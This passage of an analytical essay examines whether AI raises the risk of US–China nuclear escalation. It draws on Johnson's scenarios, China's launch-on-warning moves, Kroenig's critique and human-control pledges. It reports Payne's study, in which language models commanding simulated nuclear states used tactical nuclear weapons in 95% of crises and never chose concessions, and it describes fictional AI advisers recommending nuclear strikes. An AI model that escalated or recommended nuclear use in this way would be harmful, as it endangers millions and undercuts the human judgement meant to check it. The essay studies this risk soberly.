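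AI may matter more in the warning system. The United States requires both infrared satellites and ground radars to detect an attack before it launches its land-based missiles in response. The two work on different physical principles, so the same fault is unlikely to mislead both. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Chinese experts are interested in merging data from different sensors and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. This could undermine this kind of safeguard, because if one program interprets all the data, its mistakes can defeat both checks at once. China could then escalate by accident when the United States had not launched a missile.

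### China's move towards launch on warning

China's nuclear forces are the best place to look for evidence of the later steps in Johnson's argument. In its latest annual report on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the US Department of War judges that China probably made progress in 2024 towards "early warning counterstrike", a posture similar to launch on warning. In 2024 and early 2025 China put up two more satellites that probably detect missile launches. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as such a posture would require. Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

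The Department of War also thinks that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists could not find enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. Korda adds that China seems to be developing the same two-sensor confirmation the United States uses, which would be reassuring if AI does not erode it.

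Silos give a country a reason to launch on warning, because an enemy can see where they are and a missile inside one survives only if the silo withstands the attack or the missile is launched first. CSIS argues that American cruise missiles could destroy China's silos, and that the silos add little to China's second-strike capability unless China has better early warning and a mature ability to launch under attack.

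Johnson predicted roughly this behaviour, but it is harder to link it to the causes he gave. The Department of War writes that Beijing wants to deter a nuclear first strike and coercion, and probably also increasingly wants to keep adversaries from intervening in a conventional war. The department's discussion of China's nuclear forces does not mention AI as a cause.

Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, gives more support to Johnson's reasoning. In Zhang's account, China's main motive for the buildup is fear that its forces would not survive American attacks and that American missile defences would stop what was left. But AI is unlikely to have started the buildup. Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force in 2015–16, when Chinese military writers were only beginning to take an interest in AI.

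The prediction did not depend on AI either. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), which Johnson cites, had already described how threats to China's retaliatory force could create strong pressure to expand it or to adopt launch on warning. Conventional weapons still worry Chinese strategists. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a report suggesting that the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 may have raised fears in Chinese defence circles about the security of China's own deterrent. The Americans used stealth bombers and bunker-busting bombs, neither of which depended on a breakthrough in AI.

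China has not taken every risky step that Johnson feared. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy, although its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced an existential threat. The evidence on nuclear war-fighting is more mixed. The Department of War thinks China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit limited counterstrikes against military targets.

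### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed that cheap conventional drones can destroy aircraft built to carry nuclear weapons. It had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries, and it used them to attack several air bases where Russia kept long-range bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. The attack was a real case of entanglement, because Russia had been using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to destroy part of Russia's nuclear force.

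AI played a supporting role. Human operators steered the drones remotely, and Ukraine's security service said that AI took over when a drone lost its signal. It is unclear how many hits depended on AI. Surprise and smuggling achieved much of what Johnson expected from intelligent swarms. Bombers parked in the open are also far easier to find than submarines or moving launchers.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence against Johnson, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow had no reason to mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear first strike. Russia also still had its land-based missiles, submarines and most of its bombers, so it could be confident of retaliating against anyone. If American drones destroyed a similar number of Chinese launchers, Beijing would have to consider whether nuclear missiles were coming next, and it would have far fewer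 weapons left for retaliation than Russia did.

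## Does the danger come from AI, or from politics and human choice?

Whether a new weapon makes nuclear war more likely depends on which country has it, as Kroenig argues in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021). Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, published the article in the same journal as Johnson's 2020 article. He doesn't mention Johnson, but he criticises the kind of argument Johnson makes. His own argument runs as follows:

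1. States use new technology to pursue aims they already have. Bakers and arsonists both use fire, with very different results.
2. The United States and its allies want to preserve the existing international order. When they dominated militarily after the Cold War, they did not attack nuclear-armed great powers or those powers' allies.
3. China and Russia want to change that order. China, for example, has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force.
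4. Nuclear war is most likely to grow out of a regional conventional war.
5. So technology that makes it easier for China to seize Taiwan raises the risk of nuclear war, while technology that keeps American and allied forces ahead lowers it.

Kroenig therefore wants the leading democracies to invest more in new military technology and to deny it to China and Russia.

He also disputes the idea that a state might fire its nuclear weapons because it must "use it or lose it". He calls this a false dilemma, since a state in a crisis has many options besides launching a nuclear attack and suffering one, such as scattering its launchers or offering a ceasefire. This objection applies to the last step of Johnson's 2020 argument, in which the weaker side adopts a riskier nuclear posture or fires first.

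Kroenig also complains that scholars treat states as interchangeable "black boxes". This is unfair to Johnson, who writes specifically about the United States and China and concedes that AI amplifies existing trends but does not create them. Like Kroenig, he thinks politics comes before technology.

They disagree about whether American AI is safe because American aims are defensive. Suppose China blockades Taiwan, and the United States uses AI-guided drones to sink Chinese submarines and reopen the sea lanes. Washington wants only to restore the status quo, but Beijing may still fear for its nuclear-armed submarines, and this misunderstanding is all that Johnson's mechanism requires.

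Kroenig relies on a standard account of war in which rapid shifts in power are dangerous. He applies it to Chinese gains, but it should apply to American gains too. If American AI were about to leave China's forces much weaker, Beijing would have a reason to act before that happened.

The two arguments are still compatible, because Kroenig mostly explains how a war would start and Johnson how it would turn nuclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war over Taiwan has a 10% chance of starting and then a 10% chance of going nuclear, so the overall risk of nuclear war is 1%. If American AI cuts the chance of war to 6% but doubles the chance that a war goes nuclear, the overall risk rises to 1.2%. If it cuts the chance of war to 4%, with the same doubling, the overall risk falls to 0.8%.

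So Kroenig would have to show that American AI deters enough wars to outweigh the fear it causes. America's past restraint is relevant, but it has not reassured Beijing. According to Zhang, fear of American attack is the main motive for China's nuclear buildup. Johnson would have to show that a war is more likely to go nuclear with AI than the same war, fought for the same aims, without it.

### The stability-instability paradox

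In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out that nuclear weapons could make small wars more likely. If two countries can destroy each other, neither will want an all-out war. But if both are confident of this, a border raid or a blockade may look safer, because the other side will not dare to escalate far. This is called the stability-instability paradox. The usual example is India and Pakistan, which fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

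In *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) compares two readings of the paradox. On the "red-line" reading, which he says is dominant, the fear of nuclear war limits how far small conflicts escalate, so they are unlikely to become nuclear. On the "brinkmanship" reading, there is no reliable limit. States start small conflicts partly because these might get out of control, and they hope the other side will back down first. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

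Johnson prefers the brinkmanship reading and thinks AI strengthens the case for it, because AI leaves leaders less time to deliberate, makes fighting more confusing and adds new ways to misread the enemy. He also doubts that better AI would help. He borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's comparison to a game of chicken, which better brakes do not make safer because the drivers go faster to frighten each other as much as before. A government with better warning systems might likewise take bigger risks. If so, the danger comes largely from what governments are trying to do to each other, and engineers cannot remove it.

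This argument fits awkwardly with the 2020 article, in which the danger came from China's doubts about its ability to retaliate. The paradox arises when both sides can retaliate and know it. Both dangers can be real, since a secure Chinese arsenal might lead to more clashes while making each one less likely to turn nuclear. But Johnson does not say which effect would be larger, so it is unclear whether he should welcome a buildup that makes China's forces more secure.

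### A fictional war in 2030

Johnson illustrates the brinkmanship reading with two short stories about Taiwan. In one, set in 2030, American and Chinese leaders take advice from AI systems that both countries rushed out before finishing the tests. The crisis reaches the brink of nuclear war in less than an hour and a half.

| Time | What happens | What moves the story on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | Taiwan re-elects a pro-independence president, and hardliners gain influence in Washington and Beijing | Political aims |
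| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel that is spying in Taiwan's waters, and sinks it | Accident, after a human decision to send the vessel |
| 06:50–07:15 | Bots and deepfakes spread, hackers attack American and Taiwanese systems, and China's automated logistics start up | Machine outputs and human plans |
| 07:20 | The American AI recommends a show of force | Machine output |
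| 07:25 | The White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait | Human decision |
| 07:35–07:45 | The Chinese AI warns of an American attack and recommends a conventional strike on American forces | Machine output |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorise the strike | Human decision |
| 07:55 | The American AI recommends a limited nuclear response | Machine output |
| Afterwards | Leaders on both sides authorise a nuclear exchange, and millions die | Human decision |

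People authorise every major attack in the story, and each time they follow a machine's advice. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. Chinese leaders have about five minutes between the AI's recommendation and their decision, so they can approve or reject the advice but can hardly check it.

The story is least convincing at 07:55, because Johnson does not explain why an AI would recommend nuclear weapons against a conventional attack, or why a president would agree. Kroenig's objection applies here, since Washington would have many other ways to respond. The story also assumes that the United States has accepted China's ability to retaliate, yet Chinese leaders fear a disarming strike.

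AI has more independence in Johnson's other story. An ailing Xi Jinping invades Taiwan to secure his legacy, and Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon responds by bombing the naval base that houses China's missile submarines. Beijing sees this as an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent, attacks American bases and detonates a nuclear device high above the Pacific as a warning. A political decision starts this war, as Kroenig would expect. The drones make it worse, and it becomes nuclear because of entanglement.

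Johnson says the stories illustrate and test assumptions but do not predict anything. They show that his argument is coherent and make its weak steps easier to find. A planner could also turn them into a war game to see whether real officers behave as Johnson imagines. However, the stories can't show how likely such a war is. Because Johnson chose the endings, they also can't support the brinkmanship reading over its rival, although he says they do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson 2025) retells the 2030 story with Taiwan's AI in place of America's, and the nuclear exchange now comes within 48 hours. Someone else could write a version in which a general asks for another hour and the crisis passes, a possibility Johnson mentions in a footnote.

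### From weapons to advice

By 2026 Johnson's main concern had shifted from weapons to the advice leaders receive. Generative AI can produce detailed accounts of what an enemy intends and what it might do next, and Johnson fears that leaders will treat these as forecasts. If they see simulated nuclear wars often enough, nuclear war may start to seem normal. They may also mistake an ambiguous move for a hostile one because an AI system labels it hostile with apparent certainty, and their reaction may provoke the attack they feared.

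He illustrates this with another story, set in 2028. An American AI estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. The United States raises its alert level. A Chinese AI interprets this as preparation for an attack, so China mobilises its missile launchers, and the American AI raises its estimate to 95%.

The last step is a mistake in reasoning. To go from 82% to 95%, the AI must treat the launcher movements as about four times as likely if China is planning to strike as if it isn't. That might be reasonable on an ordinary day, but after an American alert, a frightened China would probably move its launchers whether or not it planned to strike. The movements are therefore weak evidence of its plans, and the estimate should stay close to 82%. Human analysts can make the same mistake. AI makes it more dangerous if leaders trust the number more than they would trust an analyst,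 or if they act on it sooner.

This version of Johnson's argument depends on leaders deferring to machines, and no longer on drones that can find submarines. The evidence for such deference is mixed. Johnson cites studies in which people accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, especially under stress. He also cites a 2024 war game about Taiwan in which leaders took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the AI's reasoning. He thinks such delays could also raise tensions, though in his 2030 story another hour might have prevented the war. AI might also calm a crisis by showing that a suspicious troop movement is routine.

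### What happens when AI models play the leaders?

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI models behave when they command nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated crises, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

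At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. But the games reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action before the accident rule escalated it.

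Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. The result is still relevant to Johnson because he expects AI to have the most influence when leaders are short of time.

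Payne's experiment is an imperfect test of Johnson's fear about advice, however. The models played presidents and made the decisions themselves, whereas an adviser has to persuade someone who may say no. The experiment had no human leaders, so it cannot show whether they would defer to a machine. The models were also playing a game with winners and losers, in which one of the two leaders had an unpredictable, risk-tolerant character. A model asked for neutral advice might be more cautious. Still, the results give a reason to worry about what an AI adviser would recommend, especially with a deadline approaching.

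A better experiment would give the same crisis to many teams of officials, half with an AI adviser and half without, and compare how often each half escalated. This would come close to the comparison that Johnson's argument needs.

### Does human control remove the danger?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Their agreement rules out letting a machine launch nuclear missiles by itself.

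The two governments went further in 2026. In May they agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington in September, the Chinese readout said that "AI must be kept under human control". The American readout announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving it. Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification.

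Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

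None of these pledges would have prevented the 2030 war in one of Johnson's stories, because people authorised the bomber flight, the Chinese strike and the nuclear exchange. The November understanding could have prevented the drone attack on the aircraft carrier in his other story, if China had built its drones to hold fire when they lost contact. But it would not have prevented the invasion of Taiwan or the American attack on the submarine base.

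Most of Johnson's 2020 argument also depends on human decisions. American officials buy the drones and choose the targets, and leaders in Beijing decide whether to adopt launch on warning. In the final crisis, a person may still give the order to fire, but with only a few minutes to decide and a screen showing an attack that isn't real.

### What would help with the rest?

In his 2025 report for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Johnson calls for international safety standards for military AI, realistic testing, and arms control agreements that restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations. He would require several people to confirm any high-stakes military action before it is taken. He also recommends joint war games and better training in the limits of AI.

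Testing and safety standards would mainly reduce accidents. The new incident channel could help when an accident happens anyway. In Payne's games, only the player who had suffered an accident knew it was accidental. A real government could call its rival and explain that a drone had malfunctioned, though this would help only if the rival believed it.

Requiring several people to confirm an incoming attack is sensible, but it adds little protection if they all rely on the same AI. It would help more if at least one of them had to judge the raw radar or satellite data without AI. Johnson has since suggested borrowing the "timeout" from medicine, in which doctors stop to check their reasoning before they settle on a diagnosis. A country that plans to launch on warning may not have time for one. This gives Washington a reason to tolerate a more secure Chinese arsenal, because China would have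 time for a timeout if it were confident that enough of its missiles would survive an attack.

The 2025 proposals do much less about inadvertent escalation. To reduce that risk, China could keep its nuclear missiles away from its conventional ones, and both countries could promise not to attack each other's nuclear command and warning systems. These measures would help with or without AI, but they have military drawbacks. Keeping the two kinds of missiles together may discourage an American attack on China's conventional ones. American commanders would also want to destroy radars that help China target their ships, even if China uses the same radars to watch for a nuclear attack.
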